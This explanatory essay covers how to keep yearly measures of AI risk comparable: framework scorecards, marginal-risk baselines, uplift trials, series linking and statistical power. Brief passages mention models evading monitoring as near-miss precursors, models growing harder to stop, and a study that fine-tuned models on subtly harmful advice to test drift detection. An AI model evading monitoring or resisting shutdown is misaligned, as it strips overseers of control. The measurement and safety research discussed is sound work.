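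The paper's tables give governance scores of 35% for OpenAI and 38% for G42, an Abu Dhabi company, while its discussion gives 39% and 42%. The second pair may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. The difference is small, but the higher figure would raise OpenAI's overall score by one point, enough to tie with Anthropic. News outlets would probably report a similar change between two yearly editions.

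Simple agreement rates can look better than they are, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters answer 100 yes-or-no questions about a company. Each says yes to 20, and they give the same answer to 84. If they had answered at random with the same number of yeses, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which means the raters achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. This is a much weaker result than 84% agreement suggests.

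High agreement between raters within one year doesn't make scores from different years comparable. Both raters could become stricter after reading better documents, and their agreement (kappa) would stay the same while every score fell. To detect this, raters can rescore a sample of last year's documents, ideally without seeing the old scores.

*Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) builds several of these safeguards into a scorecard of how much say affected people have over AI. Each version has a frozen codebook, two people code a sample of the evidence, and a public log separates changes to the rules from new evidence about companies. The log is especially useful because only a change to the rules breaks the series. Mushkani promises figures for agreement between raters but does not report any.

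Missing evidence also complicates scoring. Mushkani calculates three scores, one that counts missing evidence as failure, one that ignores it, and one that counts it as success. OpenAI scored 0.32 when missing evidence was ignored, but the raters had found evidence for only about 40% of the indicators. If the gaps were spread evenly, the other two scores would be about 0.13 and 0.73. A company's score could therefore change a lot just because raters found more documents.

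Even a frozen rule can move if it depends on the other companies. Mushkani scores counts, such as the number of languages a service supports, against a reference value near the top of the current group:

score = log(1 + count) / log(1 + reference value), up to a maximum of 1

A company with ten languages scores 0.79 if the reference value is 20. If a later version raises the reference value to 50 because competitors have added languages, the same company scores 0.61 even though it has changed nothing. Keeping the first version's reference value would avoid this drop.

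### Rescoring old documents

Company documents have one great advantage over AI models and expert opinions, which is that anyone can keep a copy. When the rules change, raters can apply the new rules to the old documents. In this invented example, they also apply the old rules to the new documents:

| Average score | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 documents | 40 | 30 |
| 2026 documents | 46 | 35 |

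A scorecard with only the original scores would show a fall from 40 to 35, even though the documents improved by six points under the old rules and five under the new ones. The stricter rules hid this improvement by lowering the scores by 10 or 11 points. The comparison should cover the same companies in both years, because new companies can shift an average just as new survey respondents can.

When xAI replaced its February 2025 framework with a new version in August, Stelling and colleagues scored both versions against the same criteria. The new version repeatedly used "may" where the old one had used "would", and it dropped a commitment to have outside experts test the company's safeguards. The scores for outside verification and several other criteria fell. Because the criteria were the same, the lower scores reflect weaker commitments, though xAI's practice may not have changed.

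Scores also need a date because companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic's score of 34% applies to its May 2025 framework. In February 2026, the company published a new version that removed its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. The assessment does not cover that version, so a researcher studying a law that took effect between the two would have to score both versions.

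Rescoring works less well when the new rules cover a topic that nobody used to discuss. A 2023 report may not mention how a developer monitors AI agents, because nobody had asked. Scoring that omission as zero would make later reports look like progress, even if the developer had monitored its agents all along. It is better to mark such answers as unknown and compare the two years only on questions that developers had reason to address in the older documents.

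## Choosing a baseline and revising earlier figures

Even when the figures for every year are comparable, someone has to choose which year to compare the latest one with. In this invented series, that choice decides whether an AI service seems to have become safer:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per million uses | 40 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 66 |

The 2025 rate is 27% lower than in 2023, 10% higher than in 2022 and 65% higher than in 2021. If a law took effect in January 2024, a minister could truthfully say that the rate has fallen by more than a quarter since the year before the law, while an opponent could point out that it is still higher than in 2022. Averaging 2021 to 2023 gives a baseline of 63, and the 2025 rate is about 4% above that. An average depends less on one unusual year, but this rate was rising so steeply that the average is well below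 its level when the law took effect.

No single year suits every purpose. The best protection is to name the baseline in advance, before anyone knows which choice will favour whom.

The baseline year also needs the most careful measurement. In its training material for reviewers of national greenhouse gas inventories, the GHG Management Institute warns that biases matter most in the base year and the latest year, because those two determine the trend. If the 2021 figure above had missed a fifth of the harms, the true rate would have been 50, and the rise since then would be 32% instead of 65%. The same error in 2022 would not affect that comparison. This is a problem for AI, because publishers often measure the first year of a new series worst.

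### Two baselines for marginal risk

A system's marginal risk depends on what the system is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the next example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, each new model raises that chance by 10% relative to the previous model, and developers accept any increase below 20%.

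| Models released | Yearly risk | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.73% | 10% | 573% |

All 20 models are acceptable when measured against a post-AI baseline, even though the risk ends up nearly seven times as high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". With a pre-AI baseline, the second model is already over the limit.

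A post-AI baseline is still reasonable for deciding whether releasing one more model would make the world more dangerous today. It is a poor basis for a yearly series because the baseline changes with every release. In principle, an analyst could recover the total change in risk by multiplying together the relative changes from each release. But every developer would have to name the model it compared against and publish a number, not just a statement that its model adds "no meaningful risk".

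The Forum also says that a baseline fixed in, say, 2023 could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it leaves out changes in the threat unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. Suppose the risk was 1% in 2023, would be 1.5% today without AI, and is 2% today with it. The risk has doubled since 2023, but AI accounts for only half of the increase. A pre-AI baseline can mean either the world as it was in 2023 or today's world without AI. Only the second isolates what AI adds, and someone has to measure it again each year.

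### Judging risk relative to competitors

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Some companies use both pre-AI and post-AI baselines. For example, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. But its May 2025 policy also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

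*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found similar provisions in other safety frameworks. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Microsoft considered what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models.

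Meta's version would cause the most problems in a yearly series. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Once two companies have models that can each make the scenario possible, neither model is essential, so both could fall below the threshold. A table of Meta's yearly ratings could then show an improvement in the year the danger spread to a second company.

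The companies have a point that strict safeguards on one model may achieve little if an attacker can already use an equally capable model with no protection. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general, but they doubt that a company can reliably make this particular judgement. It would have to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not raise the total risk. Developers struggle to establish how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

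The total also stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. For accidents, the total depends on how many people use each model. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each, and one user in 100,000 comes to harm with weak safeguards and one in 500,000 with strong ones. If one company has weak safeguards and the other has strong ones, 120 people come to harm, and that number rises to 200 if the second company weakens its safeguards to match the first.

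European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this as related to marginal risk. The baseline can change under both approaches, but under GAMAB it can only become safer, because each system has to be at least as safe as the last. The AI companies' version tolerates small increases in risk, so their baseline can also become more dangerous.

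The provisions are also recent, which creates a series break within companies' own reports. OpenAI's framework had no such clause in 2023, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and removed part of it in September. An analyst who compares a company's risk assessments from different years should first check what "added risk" meant in each.

### When people refuse to work without AI

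Measuring what today would look like without AI requires people who are willing to work without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes how METR ran short of such people in its experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they already planned to do, METR randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the programmers recorded how long each one took.

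| Trial | Programmers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning programmers went from being 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. METR thinks AI probably became more helpful, but considers the later figures very weak evidence of how much. More programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

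A trial like this can make AI appear less useful over time even when it is becoming more useful. Suppose there are 100 equally long tasks. In the first year, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average of 23%. A year later it saves 10% on the 60 and 70% on the 40, so the true average is 34%. But programmers now hold back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The 70 tasks they submit average a 19% saving, which is lower than the year before.

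*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern in METR's data. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample and 12% on tasks the programmers had expected it to shorten a lot. If the programmers mostly held back tasks of that kind, the published saving is too low.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some people who would have accepted the inconvenience for more money. METR believes people stayed away mainly because they expected more of AI, but because the pay and the technology changed together, it can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Keeping the pay at $150 would have cost more, but it would have ruled out the pay cut as an explanation.

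Questionnaires don't require anyone to give up AI. In a METR survey from May 2026, participants' median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But METR's first trial had shown that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be unreliable. Such estimates may become even less reliable once people can barely remember working without AI.

Another solution is to change the baseline from no AI to an older model. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all worked on the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, so nobody had to work without AI or could hold back tasks. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

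This is a post-AI baseline, and chaining trials together could extend it into a yearly series. If next year's model were again 1.8 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, it would be about 3.2 times as fast as Opus 4.6. Each trial would have to include the previous trial's model, so the developer would have to keep that model available. The chain would still not measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

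### Recruiting a new control group each time

A no-AI baseline is easier to keep when researchers set the tasks and recruit people who have no established way of doing them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked the second group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

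Losses were small and balanced, with thirteen people in the AI group and twelve in the internet group dropping out or missing too many sessions. In METR's trial, by contrast, the missing people and tasks were mostly those for which AI mattered most.

AI made no significant difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave a success rate with AI that was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results are for models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best.

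Repeating the trial every year would show how much current AI helps beginners, and the new control group would absorb most other changes. The second column of this table is invented:

| Completed the core tasks | 2025 | Later repeat |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 5.2% | 20% |
| Internet only | 6.6% | 12% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −1.4 | +8 |

The later internet group might have done better because of improved videos, more able recruits or a better-equipped laboratory. Those changes would help both groups, so the difference of eight points is still a fair estimate of what AI adds. A team that reused the 2025 control group to save money would compare 20% with 6.6% and attribute more than 13 points to AI.

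For this to work, later teams would have to copy the conditions closely. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On the second day, the researchers eased the conditions for moving on from the first task. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they cut one success threshold to a fifth of its original value. A repeat should use the revised rules from the start.

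The AI also changed during the trial, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in August that participants could use. That is acceptable if the trial is meant to measure whatever leading AI is available at the time. A third group using an open-weight model kept from 2025 would help separate improvements in the models from improvements in users' skill.

Few participants finished the core tasks, so a yearly series based on completion alone would fluctuate by chance. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The step-by-step record is a more sensitive measure, and later teams should publish it in the same form.

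Even a renewable baseline will gradually become less useful. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. If a quarter of a future control group used it secretly throughout, the measured difference would shrink by about a quarter. Future recruits may also have learned their biology from chatbots, and AI will have written more of the web pages they consult. The control group's results would then reflect AI's earlier influence even if nobody in the group used AI during the study.

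### Leaving, recomputing or linking old figures

A baseline figure can change years after publication because methods improve and people find errors. Publishers can then keep the old figures, recompute the whole series with the new method, or link the old figures to the new ones.

Leaving the earlier figures unchanged takes little work and preserves the numbers that people acted on, but it leaves a break in the series. Recomputing them is the most accurate option, but it requires the original material. METR corrected its time horizons this way after finding a software error. If the material is missing for some years, the earlier figures can be linked to the new series instead.

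Greenhouse gas inventories follow detailed rules for this choice. Governments report their countries' emissions every year, using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These figures are used partly to track the effects of strategies to reduce emissions, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Time Series Consistency* (2006). The inventories therefore have much the same problem as measurements of AI risk. Because users care mainly about the trend, the IPCC prefers the same method and consistent data sources for every year. When a country improves its method, it should recalculate the earlier years too.

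If a country lacks the data to do that, *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano and colleagues, 2019) sets out several ways to fill the gap. The most reliable is usually overlap, a form of linking. In the paper's example, an imaginary country has used a simple method to estimate its methane emissions from charcoal production since 2001, but can apply a more detailed method only from 2004.

| Year | Old method | New method | New ÷ old |
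|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,000 | – | – |
| 2002 | 4,000 | – | – |
| 2003 | 4,100 | – | – |
| 2004 | 4,200 | 4,035 | 0.96 |
| 2005 | 4,800 | 4,598 | 0.96 |
| 2006 | 4,900 | 4,410 | 0.90 |
| 2007 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| 2008 | 4,800 | 4,320 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 4,900 | 4,513 | 0.92 |
| 2010 | 5,000 | 4,790 | 0.96 |

The missing figures come from this formula:

linked figure = old figure × average of (new ÷ old) over the overlap years

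The average ratio is 0.93, so the linked figure for 2001 is 4,000 × 0.93 = 3,720. The ratios vary little (standard deviation 0.028), which suggests that this way of linking is suitable here. The guidelines advise against it if the two methods show different trends.

Linking changes the conclusion. If the country left the old figures alone and switched to the new method in 2004, emissions would seem to have grown by 20% between 2001 and 2010, from 4,000 to 4,790. With the linked figure, growth is 29%. Some uncertainty remains, because the old method alone gives 25%. The two estimates differ because the ratio in 2010 was 0.96, above its average.

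When a method changes, the IPCC prefers several years of overlap between the old and new methods to just one. This matters even more for AI because many of the series grow so quickly. Suppose both methods are used on an incident database for one year, and the old method finds 100 incidents while the new one finds 130. If the new method always finds 30% more, an earlier count of 40 should become 52. If it always finds 30 more, the count should become 70. One year of overlap can't show which correction is right, but applying both methods to a sample from an early year could.

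### Filling gaps without an overlap

Surrogate data are figures that move closely with the missing ones. Inventory compilers use surrogates such as population, fuel sales or the number of vehicles. A team measuring exposure to AI might know that people used a chatbot for 200 million hours in 2024 but have no survey for 2025. If subscriptions rose by 30%, it could estimate 260 million hours. That estimate would be too low if each subscriber also began to use the service twice as much. Witi and colleagues recommend testing several surrogates to find the one that correlates best, and not relying on surrogates for long periods.

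Interpolation fills a gap between two measured years. In another of the guidelines' examples, a statistics office has emissions figures of 4,235 for 2003 and 4,655 for 2007, but none for the years between. The difference is 420 over four years, or 105 a year, which gives 4,340, 4,445 and 4,550 for the missing years. This is reasonable only if the series is steady. A straight line would also be wrong for most measures of AI capability. If a score rises from 10 to 160 in two years, a straight line puts the middle year at 85, whereas constant percentage growth puts it at 40.

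A more serious problem arises if a law took effect during the gap. Interpolation spreads the change evenly over the missing years, so it hides any sudden drop that followed the law. The guidelines tell compilers to check, before interpolating, whether an event such as legislation or a conflict affected the missing years.

Extrapolation extends a trend beyond the last measurement, or back before the first. It is suitable for short periods with a constant trend, and those compiling the figures replace the estimates when real data arrive. Extrapolated figures cannot provide evidence about a policy's effect, because they assume the trend continued unchanged.

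The guidelines also caution that the standard techniques are not valid when technical conditions change throughout the series, for example as industry introduces equipment that cuts emissions. Technical conditions in AI change nearly every year, so AI measurements should rely less on linking than emissions inventories do, and publishers should keep the raw material needed to recompute earlier figures.

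A revision should apply new methods to earlier years but leave real changes in the years when they happened. If a better classifier finds more AI incidents, its publisher should apply it to old news stories too. But if an aluminium plant changes its process and emits less per tonne, the new emission rate does not apply to the years before the change. Likewise, if hospitals start checking AI recommendations more carefully in 2026 and harm falls, nobody should use the 2026 harm rate to fill a gap in the 2023 data.

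### Keeping earlier editions

The IPCC guidelines give countries that recalculate their emissions a table for reporting each year's previous figure, latest figure and percentage difference, along with the reasons. Publishers of AI risk measurements could adopt it almost unchanged. METR already does part of this by carrying the time horizons from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 on its website (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

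Old editions let outsiders check whether a revision was justified, which is especially important if a government revises the baseline for its own policy. They also show what decision-makers knew at the time. A regulator who acted on a reported rise of 50% did not necessarily make a mistake if a later edition revises the figure to 20%.

Old editions can also correct the newest figures. Here are two editions of an invented incident count, in which editors keep adding late reports:

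| | Count for 2025 | Count for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edition published in early 2026 | 240 | – |
| Edition published in early 2027 | 290 | 300 |

Someone who has only the newer edition sees a rise of 3% from 2025 to 2026. Comparing it with the older edition shows that the 2025 count grew by 21% in the year after it was first published. If the 2026 count grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 363, and the rise will be 25%. Nobody could have made this correction if the publisher had overwritten the older edition.

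## How large a change must be before it can be detected

Yearly figures would differ by chance even if the risk, the definitions and the method stayed the same. A policy's effect can be detected only if it is clearly larger than these chance differences. Before collecting any data, analysts can calculate how large the effect must be, so a government can learn whether its figures could show that a law had worked.

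### False alarms and missed effects

An analyst can mistake a chance difference for a real change (a false alarm) or dismiss a real change as chance (a missed effect). To limit false alarms, analysts set a significance level, usually 5%, and accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which means missing one such change in five.

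The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. At the 5% level, a measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the real change is exactly that large, the measured one will fall short about half the time, so the power is only 50%. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, which gives a general rule:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

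Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose a country averages 100 independent incidents a year and a law cuts that average by 10%. Comparing one year before the law with one year after would detect the effect only about one time in nine. If the first count was 100, the second would have to be 74 or lower to be significant, so the law would seem to have cut incidents by at least 26%. If researchers publish only significant results, laws like this one will look much more effective than they are.

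### Incident counts

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count typically varies by about 0.5, whatever its average. The difference between two square roots varies by about 0.71, and 2.8 times that is 1.98. If the first year's average is N, then

smallest detectable fall ≈ N − (√N − 1.98)²

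| Average in first year | Average in second year | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 64% |
| 100 | 64 | 36% |
| 400 | 325 | 19% |
| 1,600 | 1,446 | 10% |

A regulator that receives 25 reports of serious incidents a year would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the effect of a law that halved that number. Broader definitions make changes easier to detect because they include more incidents, but the extra incidents are mostly minor ones, which the law may not have been meant to prevent.

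Real incidents come in clusters, which makes changes harder to detect. If every underlying cause, such as a scam campaign, led to four records, 100 records would come from only 25 independent causes. The variance (the square of the typical variation) would be four times as high as for 100 independent incidents. The number of records would have to fall by about 64% for the change to be detectable, the same percentage as for 25 independent incidents.

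Clusters of unequal size increase the variance by more than their average size suggests. If nine in ten causes each lead to one record and the tenth leads to ten, the average is only 1.9 records per cause, but the variance is 5.7 times what it would be if the same number of records were independent.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025. To be detected, a later fall would have to be about 20% if incidents were independent, and about 37% if the variance were four times as large. These thresholds account only for chance, not for changes in reporting or exposure.

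### Test scores

On a test with 200 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, a single score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 5 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 14 points.

Scores are independent in this sense if each model takes its own set of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of one model scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's. The second may have had easier questions. If both take the same exam, hard questions lower both scores, so their effect mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

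The gain from this pairing depends on how far the models pass and fail the same tasks, which the correlation between their results measures:

paired standard error = unpaired standard error × √(1 − correlation)

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls from 5 points to 3.2, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 14 points to about 9. Detecting a 9-point difference without pairing would take 500 tasks instead of 200. The assumed correlation is a little optimistic. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found a pattern that implies a correlation of about 0.5 on many tests, which would make the smallest detectable difference about 10 points.

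When METR measured o3's time horizon on its two testing platforms, the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. The difference became significant only when METR compared the results task by task. A yearly series that replaces all its tasks can't be compared this way, which is another reason to keep a frozen core of tasks.

Models also answer the same question differently on different attempts, and averaging several attempts reduces this noise. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimated that the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds.

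Once averaging has removed most of that noise, only adding questions makes smaller differences detectable, and halving the detectable difference takes four times as many. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated in an example that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and recommended at least 1,000 for new tests. The 969 seems to be a mistake, because the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 should halve the variance, but Miller reduced it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 730. The recommendation is still reasonable, since questions are often less independent than the example assumes.

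Reading tests, for instance, ask several questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with more than 9,000 questions. DROP was therefore about as informative as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

Adding questions to a test does not help if the test is insensitive to the change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first confirmed that two samples of answers from the same unchanged model showed no difference. Kaplan then trained two small models further on medical advice, making a known share of it subtly harmful, to see how large that share had to be before the models' answers changed.

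The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. But one model's answers hardly changed when it reasoned before answering, even with three-quarters of the advice harmful. With reasoning turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on would have reported no change, no matter how many questions the test included.

When Kaplan finds no change, the result includes a limit on how large a change could have been missed. Yearly series should report this limit too. If two models score equally on the 200 paired tasks above, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −6 to +6 points, so "no significant change" could be reported even if a policy had helped or done harm.

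### Years without a catastrophe

For catastrophes, the count may be zero every year. If the yearly probability is p and years are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 26%, so ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 years without a catastrophe.

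The same arithmetic applies to tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false detections in 20 trials and reported the false detection rate as at most 14% instead of zero.

Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence about whether a policy worked. If a law halved the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%.

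Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar comparisons to work out when a safety test that finds no harmful answers is good evidence. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. Finding none in 520 prompts raises the odds of the lower rate about 14-fold. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises the odds only 1.3-fold. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers would not double the odds that the rate is half as high. Tests of feasible size can therefore give good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

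Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps more than making it longer. If a team of skilled attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response when the harm rate is around 1 in 1,000. If the team could break 90% of unsafe models but 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence of safety.

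Historians of war have a similar problem. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that large wars between states began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of simulated histories in which the risk never changed contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The calmer pattern would have to last about another 100 years before researchers could rule out chance at the usual significance level. Other methods give less cautious answers, and *Decline of war or end of positive check* (van Weezel, 2020) cites studies that identified possible turning points around 1950 and 1965.

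### Counting near misses

Meltdowns are too rare to show a trend, so nuclear regulators count precursors, which are events that could have led to a meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event usually qualifies if it raised the probability of damage to the reactor core to at least one in a million, or by at least that much. The NRC calls events at one in 1,000 or above "significant" precursors and reports them to Congress.

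To estimate this probability, analysts start from what happened and ask what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. In this invented example, the backup generators fail one time in 1,000, a separate cooling pump fails one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in five. Multiplying these gives one in 250,000, so the power loss is a precursor.

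Plants must report such events by law. For NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts reduced 165 reports to nine precursors and added a tenth from an inspection. They found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, enough for a statistical test with limited power. If the expected total for the first five years had been 37, the expected total for the next five would have had to be about 65, or 76% higher, for a test to detect the rise reliably.

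The NRC found no significant increase in precursors, but its test could easily have missed a rise of 30% or 40%. The result is therefore too weak to support the NRC's conclusion that its oversight remained effective. Precursors involving failed emergency generators reached 16 in three years, equalling the programme's record, but still showed no significant ten-year trend.

The number of precursors also does not always track the total risk. Two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of the risk, so one more event of that kind would add far more risk than a dozen ordinary ones. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell about 14-fold between 1969–1979 and 1980–1981, as precursors became less dangerous but no rarer.

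A similar programme for AI might count cases in which a model evaded monitoring, or in which intruders reached a model's weights, without any harm resulting. The link to catastrophe would be:

yearly catastrophe risk ≈ precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are 50 precursors a year and each has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is 0.5%. If a law halves the number of precursors, one year of counts before the law and one year after it are just enough to detect the change. Detecting the same halving from catastrophes alone would take about 9,000 years of records before the law and another 9,000 after it.

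This gain depends on the chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe staying the same. If precursors halve but models become twice as hard to stop once something has gone wrong, that chance doubles and the risk is unchanged. Analysts also have to know the main routes to catastrophe and how the remaining safeguards depend on each other. If one fault can disable both the monitoring and the shutdown system, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the risk.

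These assumptions are much more reasonable for reactors than for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear risk assessment relies on experts being able to specify most failures in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. Nuclear plants also have resident inspectors and face severe penalties for failing to report, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". For AI, near misses seem more useful for tracking particular routes to harm than for estimating a total probability of catastrophe.

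Precursor series can also stop being comparable from year to year. In 1987, the US programme identified 63 precursors but moved 30 of them out of its main results because their risk was below a new threshold. Because the selection rules and risk models had changed in many such ways, Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) confirms that the screening criteria have changed. The NRC's statement that the latest ten-year total is the lowest ever therefore warrants some caution.

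### Fast trends

Rapid growth can hide a policy's effect even when the measurements are precise. If a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for time horizons, it grows about tenfold in a year. A policy that lowers it by 20% reduces that growth to about eightfold. The difference equals about five weeks of growth, so if testers run the second year's test five weeks late, they will measure a tenfold increase and see no effect. If they run it five weeks early, they will see an effect even without a policy.

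Even with the date fixed, analysts need to know how fast the quantity would have grown without the policy. If the true doubling time was 3.96 months instead of 3.6, the quantity would grow about eightfold in a year with no policy. A 10% error in the doubling time would therefore look the same as the policy's effect. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%, is good evidence that growth is fast, but it may not be precise enough to detect a 20% effect.

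A change is harder to detect when there is little data from before it. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures of AI capability, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, so its analysis had little power to detect an acceleration on that measure.

Policies that slow growth are easier to detect than policies that cause a single drop, if analysts can wait. If a law lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.5, then after one year the quantity will be 37% lower than it would otherwise have been, and after two years it will be 60% lower. A one-off drop of 20% stays at 20%, while uncertainty about the underlying trend keeps growing.

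### Raising the power

Frequent measurement helps separate a policy's effect from a trend. If the periods before and after the policy are equally long, estimating a steady trend as well as a sudden drop doubles the standard error of the estimated drop. Suppose each measurement is typically off by 20%, independently of the others. Monthly measurements for a year on each side of the policy could then detect a drop of about 37%, and weekly measurements could detect a drop of about 20%.

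The gain from measuring more frequently is often smaller in practice. The best capability score changes only when a developer releases a better model, no matter how often testers measure it. Splitting a yearly incident count into weekly counts adds no incidents, though it does show the earlier trend and the date of any break.

Paired designs need less data, but testers have to keep old models and tasks, and survey teams have to stay in touch with the same experts.

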